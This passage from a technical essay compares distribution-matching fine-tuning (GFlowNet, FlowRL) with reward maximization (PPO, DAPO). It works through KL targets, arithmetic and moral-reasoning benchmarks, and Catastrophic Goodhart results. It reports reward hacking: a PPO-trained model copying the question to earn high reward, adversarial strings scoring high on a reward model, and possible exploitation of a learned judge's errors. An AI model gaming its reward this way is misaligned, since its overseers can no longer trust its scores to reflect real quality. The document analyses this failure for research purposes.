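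Fully correct policies in the four-answer example can differ widely in their divergence from the base model. KL(π||a) is 0.69 for the filtered target, 1.20 for always-B and 3.00 for always-D. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(a||π), which is infinite for any policy that never produces A. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the base model because it learns from the model's own samples. In the digit experiment, supervised training on the filtered target, the fully correct distribution closest to the base model, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

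Self-SFT has the same kind of target but forgot more. A likely reason is that the small network could learn from the exact probabilities of its ten possible labels, while a language model trains on only a few sampled answers to each prompt and can overfit to them. Overfitting moves it away from the base model, even though the base model wrote those answers. DPG draws new samples throughout training, so it may avoid some of this damage, but neither paper tested this.

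### Fifty worked solutions

Hu and colleagues reported that GFlowNet fine-tuning did much better than PPO on an arithmetic test. The instruction-tuned GPT-J model had to solve problems such as 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 with a calculator that could add or subtract only two numbers at a time. Training used 1,000 problems with three or four numbers, and the test also included problems with five. The table gives the accuracy for each problem length.

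| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt, no training | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked solutions in the buffer | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| GFlowNet, 10 worked solutions in the buffer | 58.6% | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| GFlowNet, no worked solutions in the buffer | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

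Before GFlowNet training began, the researchers put 50 worked solutions into the replay buffer. PPO learns from its own samples and had no such buffer. Without the worked solutions, GFlowNet fine-tuning did worse than PPO at every length. The test therefore supports using the GFlowNet loss to learn from good examples that the policy did not generate, but it does not show that matching a distribution works better than maximizing a reward when both methods have to find the solutions themselves.

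Hu and colleagues also credit distribution matching with protecting the model from a faulty reward. They computed the reward from the base model's probabilities, adding three more worked solutions to the prompt to improve those probabilities. The model trained with PPO learned to copy the question instead of using the calculator, and the copies received high rewards. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the log reward was −2.39 for the copy and −11.72 for the correct solution.

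GFlowNet training uses the reward as the target weight, so a model that matched the target exactly would produce this useless copy about 11,000 times as often as the correct solution. The researchers also lowered the temperature on the weights to 0.5 by the end of training, which squares the ratio to more than 100 million. In the other two pairs they published, the bad output also has the higher reward. If these examples are typical, the GFlowNet model solved the problems because it did not match its target. The worked solutions probably prevented the match by keeping the model near correct answers.

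### A faulty reward is part of the target

A calculation shows how much protection an exact match provides. Suppose the base model writes one bad text with a probability of one in a million. All its other texts are good and get the same reward, but the reward function mistakenly scores the bad text 2 points higher. The tilted target multiplies the bad text's probability relative to the others by exp(2/β).

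| β | Factor for the bad text | Its share of the tilted target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.15 | 617,000 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The bad text makes up more than half of the target once β falls below about 0.145, because 2/β then exceeds log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. The protection comes from β and from the text's rarity under the base model. Changing the divergence does not help, because every divergence is zero only when the model matches this target. KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the same β has the same target, so it gives the same protection. Plain reward maximization gives none, because its optimal policy always produces the bad text.

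Incomplete training can provide some protection by accident. A million samples from the base model contain the bad text once on average, so a short training run may never sample it. A yes/no reward also limits the damage, because it multiplies the probability of a bad text that passes by the same factor as the good ones, however large the error in its underlying score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards that equal a text's true quality plus an error. The danger is greatest when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so one text in 100 million scores above 10,000. A policy that raises the chance of such a score to one in 1,000 gains at least about 10 points of average reward, but its KL from the base model is only about 0.01.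 The other 99.9% of its texts are unchanged, so their quality does not improve.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the base model. For such a reward, Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, is infinite at every β, so there is no tilted target to match. Rewards for texts of limited length always have a maximum, so Z is finite, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.

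Errors with lighter tails do less harm if they are independent of quality. If quality also has no upper limit, the optimal KL-penalized policy reaches arbitrarily high quality as β approaches zero. The one-in-a-million example breaks the independence condition because the large error falls on a bad text. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality either.

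Starling is a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model appeared light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token strings found one about 1.9 points above the average, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. This string would dominate the tilted target only if β fell below about 0.0014. Fluent but wrong answers are a more realistic danger, because the base model assigns them much higher probability.

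Filtering by a score threshold can fail too. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score's errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of the texts above the threshold falls to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Nearly all the texts that pass a high threshold then do so because of large errors.

### Whether moral reasoning needs diversity

Keeping many answers is useful only if many of them are good. Moral dilemmas seem like a natural case, since people with different values can defend different choices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, tested this idea by comparing FlowRL with four reward-maximizing methods.

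The researchers used MoReBench, a benchmark that scores a model's moral reasoning against human-written criteria. One part contains everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a particular theory, such as utilitarianism. GPT-5 normally judges the answers but was too expensive for training, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to imitate it. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the dilemmas and 69% on the theories. The table gives average scores for single answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

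| Training | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B | Theories, Qwen2.5-7B | Theories, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, scored highest in every column. Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment does not inherently require methods that preserve diversity. To explain the result, they mapped 500 high-scoring answers to each question by meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to math problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral questions mostly formed one. The trained models also gave similar advice. When asked whether a fashion blogger should praise a poor dress to stay on good terms with a brand, models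 trained with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL all recommended writing an honest review and talking privately with the brand.

FlowRL, the only distribution-matching method in the test, did not beat DAPO, the best reward-maximizing one. But it beat PPO and GRPO, which also maximize reward, in every column, so the scores do not show a general advantage for reward maximization. DAPO's scores differ from GRPO's by 0.13 to 0.21 but never exceed FlowRL's by more than 0.11, so details of the algorithms may matter more here than the choice between maximizing and matching. FlowRL is also a weak test of matching because it divides log-probabilities by answer length, which leaves little pressure to match the target's proportions.

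Reward maximization also optimizes average score, and the main comparison did not measure how many different defensible answers a model could give. The small judge appears to have supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so some of the gains may come from exploiting its errors. This is especially concerning for the theory questions, where the judge disagreed with GPT-5 almost a third of the time. The single cluster of moral answers may reflect what the criteria reward and how these models usually write, rather than how many positions a thoughtful person could defend.
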